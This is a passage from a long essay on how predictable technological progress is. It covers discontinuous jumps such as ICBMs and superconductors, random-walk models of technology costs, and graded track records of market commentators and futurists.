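| 2,575 km (1,600 miles) | 5.0 km/s | about 6,900 knots |

The fastest plane that AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* lists as crossing the Atlantic before 1957 averaged 288 knots. A ballistic missile with that horizontal speed would land 4.5 km from its launch pad. To cross the ocean, a ballistic missile must be at least 24 times as fast, so the first one to succeed was bound to break the record by a huge margin unless something else raised the record first. The R-7 missile travelled at roughly 10,000 knots.

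The United States was also developing winged missiles, which might have made the jump smaller because they fly through the air like planes and need not be nearly as fast as ballistic missiles. The air force cancelled one of them, the Navaho, in July 1957, a few weeks before the R-7 flew.

Rocket range alone would not have been enough to predict when the missile would arrive. The US Army Air Forces began a rocket test programme called MX-774 in 1946, but it ended in 1949 after three launches. Historians have often blamed its end on the air force's preference for piloted bombers, but Gainor argues that the main reasons were technical difficulty and the limited power of early atomic bombs, which could not have destroyed a target from several miles away.

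The hydrogen bomb removed much of this problem. It can release hundreds of times the energy of an atomic bomb, and the radius of destruction grows with the cube root of the energy. A bomb 200 times as powerful can therefore miss by almost six times as much and still destroy its target. In 1952 a panel under the engineer Clark Millikan still favoured a step-by-step approach. In February 1954 a panel under the mathematician John von Neumann advised speeding up the work and relaxing the required accuracy from 1,500 feet to two miles or more. The air force gave the missile high priority the next month. Its first intercontinental missile, the Atlas, flew in 1957, at about the same time as the R-7, and entered service in 1959.

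By 1954, well-informed people knew that a missile was coming and had a fair idea that it would take years rather than decades. They were less able to predict which country would have it first.

### High-temperature superconductors

Before 1986, extrapolation would have misled anyone forecasting superconductors. The record temperature for superconductivity had risen from about 4 K in 1911 to less than 30 K, an average of at most about 0.35 K a year. At that pace, it would have reached 93 K no earlier than the 2160s.

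Theory seemed to leave even less hope. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained superconductivity as the result of electrons pairing up, with vibrations of the crystal holding each pair together. The simplest version of their formula for the highest superconducting temperature is

T = 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ)

Θ measures how fast the atoms can vibrate, expressed as a temperature, and λ measures how strongly the vibrations bind the electrons. A metal with Θ at 300 K and λ at 0.3 superconducts below about 12 K, and raising λ to 0.4 raises that limit to 28 K.

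According to Grace, physicists took the theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. But the formula itself has no such limit. The limit came from a judgment about which values of Θ and λ real materials could have. In 2015 physicists found that hydrogen sulphide under enormous pressure superconducts at about 203 K, apparently through the same kind of vibrations.

A few physicists, including Vitaly Ginzburg in the Soviet Union, had argued since the 1960s that superconductivity was possible at much higher temperatures. They were right, but they couldn't say which material would do it or when. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller discovered the first copper-oxide superconductor, a ceramic, at an IBM laboratory near Zurich in 1986. It superconducted at up to 35 K, which AI Impacts counts as a 26-year jump in its own right.

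The second jump, to 93 K, came about a year later and only months after most physicists had heard of the first. At the end of 1986 a forecaster could reasonably have expected more records soon, because Bednorz and Müller had opened up a family of related ceramics that few people had tested. The record did keep rising, to around 125 K by 1988, but nothing known at the end of 1986 would have justified forecasting 93 K rather than, say, 45 K.

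### Thresholds and discoveries

The Atlantic flight and the missile were threshold jumps. In both, a quantity that engineers could already measure was rising towards a known requirement, and the record didn't change until the quantity reached it. Forecasters can roughly date such a jump by extrapolating that quantity, and they can often estimate the jump's size, because they can see the new technology's performance before it qualifies for the record.

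The bomb and the superconductors were discovery jumps, which came from new basic science. Before each discovery, optimists and sceptics had little to go on except the failures so far. Physicists could work out how much energy a bomb might release, but they had no basis for a date. After the discovery, people had six and a half years' notice of the bomb and about one year's notice of the superconductor. Much of the difference must come from what people had to build, because a bomb needed enormous factories and a new ceramic needed little more than a furnace.

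A discovery can also create a threshold. From 1940 the main question about the bomb was when somebody would have separated enough uranium-235, and a forecaster with access to the secret production figures could have extrapolated them as an aircraft engineer would extrapolate range. But the amount needed was uncertain, and anyone relying on an estimate of 600 grams would have expected the bomb too soon. For the missile, by contrast, engineers could see the threshold in 1945, but the date depended heavily on the hydrogen bomb, which didn't yet exist.

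Most discoveries don't lead to jumps. Grace glanced at a list of advances in basic science and counted about 70 from the twentieth century that looked as important as fission or the new superconductors. She thought far fewer had immediately brought a new capability. Penicillin was on the list, and the project found no jump from it. Someone who forecast a jump after every such advance would have been right about fission and the superconductors but wrong dozens of times.

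Threshold forecasts might also produce many false alarms, but these four cases can't show how many. AI Impacts chose technologies that might have jumped, and did not collect cases where people expected a technology to cross a threshold and it never did. It is also much easier in hindsight to see which component to extrapolate. A forecaster in 1947 who watched only rocket range would have missed that warhead power mattered just as much.

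## Technology costs as a random walk with drift: 53 technologies

Predicting the date of the first Atlantic flight by extrapolating the range of planes only works if range keeps growing at about its past pace. Researchers have tested this kind of assumption most thoroughly on costs, because dollars are easier to compare across technologies than miles or kelvins. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used the cost histories of 53 technologies to make thousands of forecasts as if from past dates, and measured the errors. They also derived a formula for how large such errors should be, which can be applied to share prices too.

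Cost trends differ widely among technologies. After inflation, coal cost about as much in 2015 as in 1890, while electricity from American nuclear plants had become two or three times as expensive. In 2013 dollars, a solar module cost about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how confident a forecaster could be that such trends would continue.

### An average step plus a shock

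Costs tend to change by percentages, so the model works with the natural logarithm of cost. Each year it moves by an average step, called the drift, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift and n is the shock, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year (more precisely, 9.5%).

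Earlier studies usually drew a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and treated any departure from it as temporary. If a shortage pushes solar prices 30% above the line, a forecaster using this method expects them to return to it. In the random walk model, the increase is permanent, so the forecaster starts from today's price and expects it to fall at the usual rate. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

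To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly steps and assumes that the average will continue. Two things can go wrong:

1. New shocks arrive. Each adds σ² to the variance of the error, so τ years of independent shocks add σ²τ.
2. The estimated drift is off. An average of m steps has a variance of σ²/m. The forecaster applies it τ times over, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ², giving σ²τ²/m.

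Future shocks cause the first error and past shocks the second, so the two are independent and their variances add up:

error variance = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ equals m, so if a forecast extends as far ahead as the data go back, half the variance should come from error in estimating the trend.

### A technology and a share index, ten years ahead

As an illustration, suppose a technology's cost has a drift of −10% a year and shocks of 15%, and a forecaster uses 20 years of data to forecast 10 years ahead. The forecast error in the logarithm of cost has a variance of 0.15² × (10 + 10²/20), or 0.3375, and so a standard deviation of 0.58. The drift lowers the logarithm by 1 over the ten years, which takes the cost to 37% of today's. One standard deviation either way gives a range from e^(−1.58) to e^(−0.42), or 21% to 66% of today's cost.

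The second column below repeats the sum for a share index with a drift of 6% and shocks of 18%.

| | Technology cost | Share index |
|---|---|---|
| Drift a year | −10% | +6% |
| Size of shocks | 15% | 18% |
| Error after ten years, in log terms | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Central forecast, relative to today | 37% | 182% |
| One-sigma range | 21% to 66% | 91% to 366% |
| Chance of moving against the trend over one year | 26% | 37% |
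| Chance of moving against the trend over ten years | 4% | 19% |

The shocks to the technology and the shares are almost the same size. The technology is easier to forecast because its drift is larger, and drift adds up faster than shocks, which partly cancel out. Its expected fall in cost exceeds one standard deviation of forecast error after about two and a half years. The shares take about sixteen years to reach the same point, partly because even with 20 years of data, the 6% drift can only be estimated to within about 4 percentage points either way.

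Shares are unlikely to have a large drift that everyone knows about, because investors would trade it away, as in Fama's argument about bubbles. This doesn't happen with solar panels, because a buyer who knows that they will be much cheaper in 2030 can only wait.

Not every technology has this advantage. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistors had a drift of −0.50 and shocks of 0.24, so their trend was easy to see. Aluminium had a drift of −0.02 and shocks of 0.08, a worse ratio of drift to shocks than the share index in the example. Technologies that improved faster also tended to have larger shocks, but Farmer and Lafond could only guess why.

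### 6,391 forecasts of the past

Most of the cost histories cover too few years, often 15 or 20, to test a long-range forecast of any one technology. Pooling them requires a common scale, because an error of 10% would be large for milk, whose yearly shocks were about 2%, but tiny for transistors. Farmer and Lafond divided each error by the technology's own estimated σ and then by the square root of (τ + τ²/m). If the model is right, the rescaled errors all follow the same distribution, whether they come from a one-year forecast for milk or a fifteen-year forecast for transistors. This distribution is Student's t, which resembles a bell curve but has fatter tails because the forecaster has to estimate σ as well.

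For every technology and every possible starting year, the study used only the previous six years of costs to forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. These forecasts overlap heavily, so ordinary statistical tests would have exaggerated the evidence. The study therefore compared the real errors with those from thousands of simulated datasets that had the same overlaps.

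The errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated from one year to the next. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a fraction θ of last year's shock to this year's step, which multiplies the variance over long periods by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). A θ of 0.63 fitted best, which makes the multiplier about 1.9. In the worked example, the range for the technology's cost would widen from 21–66% to about 17–80% of today's cost, and the chance that the cost ends up higher than today would rise from 4% to 10%.

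With that one adjustment, the errors of all the technologies fell close to a single distribution. θ was chosen to make the errors fit, so some of the agreement comes from that choice, although one value had to work for twenty forecast lengths at once. It is a little worrying that estimating θ from the technologies' own histories gave a lower value of about 0.25, which the errors ruled out. Those estimates from the histories are very rough, but 0.63 may also be making up for something the model lacks, such as occasional trend breaks.

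There is better evidence that breaks in cost trends are not too common. Forecast errors kept shrinking as the forecasters used more history, up to the 16 years they tested in detail. If rates of progress changed often, older data would have been misleading, and forecasts based on recent years would have done best. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic, but few technologies had enough data to judge forecasts that far ahead.

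### The solar forecast

From all 33 yearly changes in solar module costs up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15. Their central forecast for 2030 works out at about $0.15 a watt, with a one-sigma range of roughly $0.05 to $0.42, in 2013 dollars. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond also showed how to forecast when one technology will become cheaper than another. Suppose a competitor costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and its price has no trend. Solar's cost must fall by two thirds to match it, which takes about eleven years at a drift of −0.10, so solar has an even chance of being cheaper in 2024. Larger shocks to the competitor's price make the outcome in other years less certain but don't change the year when the odds are even.

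The forecast for 2030 has four years left, but prices have mostly followed it so far. According to Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, solar prices rose a little in early 2021, after years of decline, because polysilicon became much more expensive. A random walk with drift allows for occasional rises like this. Other forecasters have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it, and *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar and batteries.

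### Which technologies the data leave out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, crude oil and sugar. They needed the complete record to know which ones to drop. A forecaster in 1970 did not have that record and would have had to apply the same method to nuclear power as to every other technology.

The selection also favours the method. The test for a clear fall in cost compares a technology's drift with its shocks, so any technology that passed had to have a fairly strong trend relative to its noise. The database favoured successes even before this test, since a technology that companies gave up on early is unlikely to have left a long cost history. The results hardly changed when the researchers removed half of the 53 technologies at random, but this does not rule out selection bias, because every random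 half comes from the same selected group.

Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals. Many of the chemical records come from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the 1973 oil shock, which would have been a hard test of forecasts of petrochemical costs.

The data also mostly don't account for changes in quality, such as the differences between a 1950 television and a 1980 one. Farmer and Lafond think better data would improve the forecasts, which is plausible for this problem but not for the selection of successful technologies.

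### DNA sequencing after 2007

The model has no breaks, and the cost of reading DNA illustrates what that means in practice. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the US government, has tracked this cost since 2001 at the sequencing centres it funds. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the centres used a chemical method called Sanger sequencing until October 2007. From January 2008, the data come from newer machines that read huge numbers of short DNA fragments in parallel.

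The cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell from more than $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs*. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* puts it at about $3 million in January 2008, the year of the steepest fall in the series. The 2013 cost below is calculated from the drift that Farmer and Lafond report, so the rates are approximate.

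| Period | Cost per genome | Average fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to January 2008 | $95 million to $3 million | 42% |
| January 2008 to October 2013 | $3 million to about $5,000 | 67% |
| October 2013 to May 2022 | about $5,000 to $525 | 23% |

Someone who continued the first trend from January 2008 would have forecast about $130,000 for October 2013, or 26 times the actual cost. A forecast made before the new machines arrived would have missed by even more, because the January 2008 price already included the first savings from them.

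After the break, the model would have made the opposite mistake and forecast too steep a fall. Over 2001–2013, Farmer and Lafond's table gives DNA sequencing a drift of −0.84 and shocks of 0.83, the largest in their data, because the model can only treat the sudden fall as noise. Projecting the drift from 2013 gives a genome for less than $4 in 2022, when it actually cost $525. The true cost was within two standard deviations of the forecast, but only because that range ran from under a cent to about $2,000. Such a wide range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but a laboratory couldn't use it to plan a budget.

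Part of the break comes from a change in how NHGRI calculates the cost. The new machines produced shorter fragments, so the calculation assumes that they read each stretch of DNA about 30 times, compared with 6 for the Sanger method. But from 2008 it also assumes that a finished human genome is available as a guide for putting the fragments together, which makes the job easier. These changes can't explain a fall of several hundredfold, but they mean that the costs before and after 2008 aren't quite comparable.

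Rocket launches are a less extreme case. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that launch costs have followed a regular curve since the start of the space age, but a statistical test suggests progress sped up around 2010. Its central forecast is that costs will fall from roughly $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040, assuming the amount of payload sent to orbit grows as fast as it has since 2010. If growth drops back to an earlier, slower rate, launches will stay more expensive for longer, and the cost history doesn't show which growth rate is more likely.

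### Cost against time, or cost against production

Launch forecasts of this kind use Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. It says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Farmer and Lafond use a generalised Moore's law, in which cost depends only on time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* and found that Wright's forecast best, with Moore's close behind. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the error analysis for Wright's law on 51 products in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* and again got results similar to those from a plain time trend.

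Wright's law and Moore's law agree whenever production grows at a steady rate. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025), the cost of batteries falls by 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and production has been growing 60% a year. At that pace, production doubles about every 18 months and the cost falls 20% a year, so a graph of cost against time looks as smooth as one against production. If growth slowed to 20% a year, Wright's law would predict a cost decline of only about 8% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 20%.

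Forecasters can therefore use Wright's law to anticipate some trend breaks, but only if they can foresee the change in production, which is often no easier than forecasting the cost.

### Experts against cost curves

Governments and companies have usually relied instead on expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate of a future cost and a range around it. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared such estimates with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws for six energy technologies. They made the model forecasts using only data available by various past years, then checked both the expert and model forecasts against costs in 2019.

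The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their central forecasts were closer to it. But both the experts and the models underestimated progress for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because policies and markets changed the whole energy sector at once. That would be the kind of trend break the models leave out, and it would make the six cases less independent than they look. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though the experts' earlier ranges had been too narrow.

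Expert forecasts of technology costs can be far off. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. Similarly, in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power costs in 2050 to be half of what experts had predicted five years earlier.

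Experts have also underestimated costs. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Vested interests may explain this error, as Farmer and Lafond suggest of expert forecasts in general. But in all these cases, experts also expected less change than occurred, whether costs were rising or falling. Similarly, economists cut their growth forecasts before a recession, but not by nearly enough. Ajay Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that fast.

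Models can't replace experts for most new technologies, because there is little cost history to extrapolate. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) reports that, for machines that make hydrogen from water, equally defensible models can give very different forecasts even with the same learning rate. A promising compromise is to ask experts about things they can judge now. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rated how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising. The researchers then used the record of similar technologies to turn those ratings into cost forecasts. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%.

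### From costs to adoption

Lafond (2025), in *Forecasting technological progress*, reviews a decade of this work and sets out what remains to be done. One newer line of research studies how fast people adopt technologies. Simple exponentials fail sooner there because no technology can grow past its whole market. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if past trends continued, but warned that production was more likely than cost to deviate from an exponential.

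*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) instead uses S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. It tests them on 120 technologies, from canals to mobile phones. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the actual value, even decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level. But all 120 are mature technologies, so the test again leaves out those that stalled early. A forecaster of a young technology doesn't know whether it will mature or what its eventual level will be.

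The forecast for solar in 2050 has a 90% range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year. The median, 85, is about as much useful energy as the world consumes today, and is higher than the most aggressive scenarios from the International Energy Agency and the UN's climate panel. The bottom of the range is about a fifth of today's useful energy, close to the share that the old extrapolation gave for 2027. The Oxford Martin School, which hosts the research programme, is now extending it to the spread and performance of AI.

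## Published predictions by market callers and technology futurists

Newsletter writers, market strategists and futurists mostly make their predictions in words, so someone has to judge later whether they came true. Forecasts of solar costs are easier to check because a module has a price per watt. Several researchers and bloggers have graded whole collections of verbal predictions. Market commentators generally did no better than a simple rule. Scores for technology predictions range from under 10% to over 75%, and much of that spread comes from differences in grading criteria.

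### Newsletters and market commentators

Some investment newsletters tell readers how to split their money between shares and cash, which makes their forecasts unusually clear. *Market timing ability and volatility implied in investment newsletters' asset allocation recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1996) examined 237 such strategies from 1980 to 1992. It found no evidence that the writers raised the share portion before the market rose or cut it before the market fell, as they would have if they could foresee turning points.

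They also compared each strategy's returns with those of an equally volatile, steady mix of shares and cash. Otherwise, a letter that always recommends 100% shares would look skilled in most decades without forecasting anything. Fewer than 35% of the newsletters beat such a mix, according to a summary by Steve LeCompte. *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (Graham and Harvey, 1997) found much the same for 326 strategies between 1983 and 1995, though letters that had recently been right several times in a row may have been worth following. When the letters disagreed more, the market tended to become more volatile, but their disagreement gave no clue about its direction.

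Most commentators make less precise forecasts than newsletters do. CXO Advisory, an American investment research firm, graded 6,582 public forecasts of the US stock market made by 68 commentators between 1998 and 2012 (*Guru Grades*, 2026). It compared each forecast with the S&P 500's performance over the same period, after allowing for normal growth of about 2% in three months, 4% in six and 8% in a year. A bullish six-month forecast was therefore wrong if the index rose only 1%. Of all the forecasts, 46.9% were right.

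The firm has since graded a second set of predictions, from 2022 onward. By 2 December 2026 it had counted 1,222 predictions by 21 people, and 42% were right. On the same dates, always predicting that shares would go up would have been right 62% of the time, and always being bearish 23%. Choosing between the two by coin toss would have been right about 42.5% of the time, almost the same as the commentators.

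Only Ed Yardeni beat the always-bullish rule, getting 71% of his 51 calls right. Random calls that were bullish as often as his would have been right about 53% of the time. There is roughly a one in six chance that at least one of 21 people would beat their own random baseline by that much through luck, so his record is encouraging but not strong evidence of skill.

Eight people appear in both sets, and six of them did worse in the second. Louis Navellier fell from 60% to 46% and Jeremy Grantham from 44% to 19%. Grantham is well known for warning of earlier bubbles, and none of his 52 calls since 2022 was bullish. The scoring is a little hard on commentators like him because it gives an undated warning a deadline based on how often the commentator publishes. If a crash comes two years later, after the deadline has passed, the warning gets no credit.

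### Year-end targets

Each December, strategists at banks and brokers publish targets for where the S&P 500 will end the following year. At the end of 2021 they generally expected a rise, but the index fell 19% in 2022. A year later, the average target in Bloomberg's survey was about 4,000 for the end of 2023, but the index finished at 4,770. Both times, the strategists' targets mostly reflected the market's mood in the year that had just ended.

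A longer comparison by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, covers 2000 to 2019 and also finds the consensus predictions wrong. It still favors following the consensus over picking one expert, citing new research in which the average forecast beat even the most skilled economist. Klement's *We really are bad at forecasting* describes a test by He and colleagues (2023) of 12-month forecasts of share returns. They compared the forecasts with the assumption that next year's return will equal last year's, a poor rule because yearly returns hardly repeat. Professional forecasters and ordinary households both did worse than this rule, and company finance chiefs did only slightly better.

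CXO Advisory's second set has the newest scores for individual strategists and covers all their market calls, not just year-end targets. Mike Wilson of Morgan Stanley was right on 47% of 36 calls, Dubravko Lakos-Bujas of JPMorgan on 38% of 47, and Michael Hartnett of Bank of America on 33% of 45.

### Shiller's warning of December 1996

On 3 December 1996 the economists Robert Shiller and John Campbell told the Federal Reserve Board that American share prices were too high. Two days later the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed prices up too far.

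Their evidence was Shiller's ten-year price-earnings ratio, which stood at about 28, far above its long-run average of about 16. High ratios had tended to come before poor decades for shares, so they forecast that share prices would fall by about 40% after inflation over the next ten years.

| Date | S&P 500 at the close | Compared with the day of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1996 | 748 | – |
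| 24 March 2000 (peak) | 1,527 | +104% |
| 9 October 2002 (low) | 777 | +4% |
| 9 March 2009 (low) | 677 | −10% |

By October 2002 prices had fallen 49% from the peak, slightly less than the 51% that would have erased the whole gain since the warning. The index closed slightly below its level on the day of the warning several times in the first few months, but after April 1997 it did not do so again until February 2009. An investor who sold in 1996 and earned interest on cash was ahead by October 2002, but had been far behind for years before that.

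Shiller correctly predicted a severe fall, but more than three years too early. The ten-year forecast was badly wrong, since inflation-adjusted stock prices were about 45% higher in January 2007 than in January 1997. A century of data contains only about ten separate decades, which is very little to base a ten-year forecast on.

### Why people who call extreme events often forecast badly

A correct call of a crash or a boom makes a forecaster famous, but it may be a sign of poor accuracy overall. *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, supports this argument with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and the forecasts of inflation and interest rates that experts gave the Wall Street Journal. According to *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013), the analyst who correctly predicted the most extreme events (six) had the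 worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Sung Won Sohn came closest in the last survey of the period by predicting high inflation when few others did. He credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the previous two surveys, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang argues that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. Suppose inflation spikes in 5 of 100 quarters, and a clue, such as a shortage of expensive jeans, appears before 4 of the 5 spikes and 16 of the 95 ordinary quarters. The chance of a spike is then 4 in 20, or 20%, when the clue appears and 1 in 80 when it doesn't.

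| Forecaster | Spikes called | False alarms | Wrong yes-or-no calls | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a spike whenever the clue appears | 4 of 5 | 16 | 17 | 0.170 |
| Says 20% with the clue and 1.25% without it | 0 of 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.042 |
| Says 5% every time | 0 of 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.048 |

The count of wrong calls treats any probability below 50% as a "no". The first forecaster called four spikes that the other two never announced, and would get the most media attention. But that forecaster also has by far the worst Brier score, because the clue is too weak to justify a firm call. The second forecaster used the same clue and scored best.

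The result depends on the clue being weak. If the clue had appeared before only one ordinary quarter, four out of five alarms would have been correct, and the bold forecaster would have deserved the fame.

The survey evidence is thin. The blog Daily Speculations objected that the data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005, and a short period without a large shock will favour people who stay close to the consensus. But broader evidence supports the same conclusion. The economists Halperin and Mazlish studied average economic forecasts in 89 countries and found that, at every horizon, unusually high forecasts were too high and unusually low ones too low.

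### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from various fields rate the predictions on a five-point scale, from "a truly remarkable prediction that has materialized" down to "What were they thinking?". A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades.

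About 45% of the 1967 predictions were right. The best included satellite broadcasts straight to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst included human hibernation for months at a time and nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the predictions on computers and communication were right, compared with less than 50% in every other field. Albright thinks this is because computers were already getting cheaper and better at a steady pace in 1967, so a forecaster only had to expect the trend to continue.

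Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about the main list of innovations in *The Year 2000*. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on it. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) considers whether they meant something weaker, since they also deny in the book that they are trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they treated the 25 "less likely" innovations on a second list as even bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of 5 to 1, or 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list a higher chance. If they gave each one 90%, their Brier score was 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

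### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. They collected 81 predictions for 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology scored 1 if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, put one on sale, or used one, even experimentally.

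The predictions scored 0.76 on average. Those about information, such as sensors, hacking and command systems, averaged 0.87, while those about physical things, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, which matches Albright's finding on computers. Predictions about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons that fire at targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50.

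Several of the grading rules were generous. Kott and Perconti left out vague predictions and treated "possible if research succeeds" as a plain statement that the technology would exist. Their list also includes contradictory predictions. Two sources expected combat aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms. Someone planning the army's research in 1999 would have had to choose between them, and the average score doesn't show how. But the grading took place about two years before the deadline, which probably lowered the forecasters' scores by a few points.

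The rule also ignores timing, so a technology that arrived in 2001 counts as much as one that arrived in 2020. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues that did test timing. It counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A 20-year forecast, for example, passed if the event happened between years 14 and 26. About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14% of those for longer periods. Long-range forecasters seem to be much better at predicting which technologies will exist than when they will arrive.

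### Kurzweil and the science-fiction writers

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known technology futurist, and people disagree wildly about his record.

| Predictions | Who graded them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 147 predictions made since the 1990s | Kurzweil's own claim, often repeated by admirers | 86% right |
| Wikipedia's list of his predictions | Dan Luu, a programmer | 7% right |
| 105 statements about 2019 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | 34 volunteers, on a five-point scale | 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false, 50% false |

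The volunteers' assessment was less extreme than Kurzweil's or Luu's, and it is the most believable of the three because many people graded a complete set of predictions. An earlier exercise found that Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 were about evenly split between right and wrong, so he did much worse over twenty years than over ten.

Luu thinks Kurzweil went wrong by assuming that progress everywhere is exponential or faster, and by rounding the evidence up to fit. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would gain more than a year every year. But American life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years a year in a roughly linear trend, and extending that trend would have produced a much better forecast.

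In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, graded the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. A prediction scored 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, describes the three writers' record as not great but not terrible. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, later had an AI model extract and grade the predictions in one newspaper article by Asimov. Ten of these predictions were also in Arb's set, and the model gave seven of them the same score as Arb had, which suggests that the scoring rule is fairly repeatable, at least on clear statements.

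### Why the scores differ so much

Vague or complicated wording explains a large part of the gap between graders. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with an 80% chance of coming true, all four will come true only 41% of the time. A grader who requires every part to be right would report 41%, while one who gives credit for each part would report 80%. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a discussion of the 2009 results, adds that misunderstandings lower a forecaster's score, since most randomly generated predictions would be false.

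Graders also know what happened, so they are tempted to read the outcome into the prediction. The architect Buckminster Fuller said that a future accounting system would treat wealth as energy. Some of his fans now say he predicted Bitcoin, because computers use energy to create it. Luu checked the interview and found that Bitcoin doesn't come close to the system Fuller described. Experts make the same mistake about their own predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) lists hindsight bias among the faults he found.

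Forecasters can also score highly by predicting things that would have happened anyway. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly for very conservative predictions and for betting against people who had made rash ones. This is a good way to win bets, but it would never have warned anyone of a jump. Muehlhauser points out that nobody polled experts in 1967 on Kahn and Wiener's list, so there is no baseline for how surprising each innovation would have seemed. This is less of a problem for share prices, where the score from always predicting a rise is easy to calculate.

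People also remember the forecasters who got lucky. CXO Advisory suspects that the media start quoting commentators after a dramatic success, and its own data fit that idea. The share of correct forecasts in its first set fell from about 51% in September 2002 to 45.5% by the end of 2006, although stricter grading may be part of the reason. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, then had them bet on a new company. The examples misled participants even though they acknowledged that the selection was biased.

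To avoid this, Arb's sponsor, Holden Karnofsky, wanted futurists whose fame didn't depend on having been right, as he explains on his blog, Cold Takes. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists for a similar reason, and all of them had poor records. He chose the forecasters he found to have better records, including Caplan and the early leaders of Microsoft, from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison.

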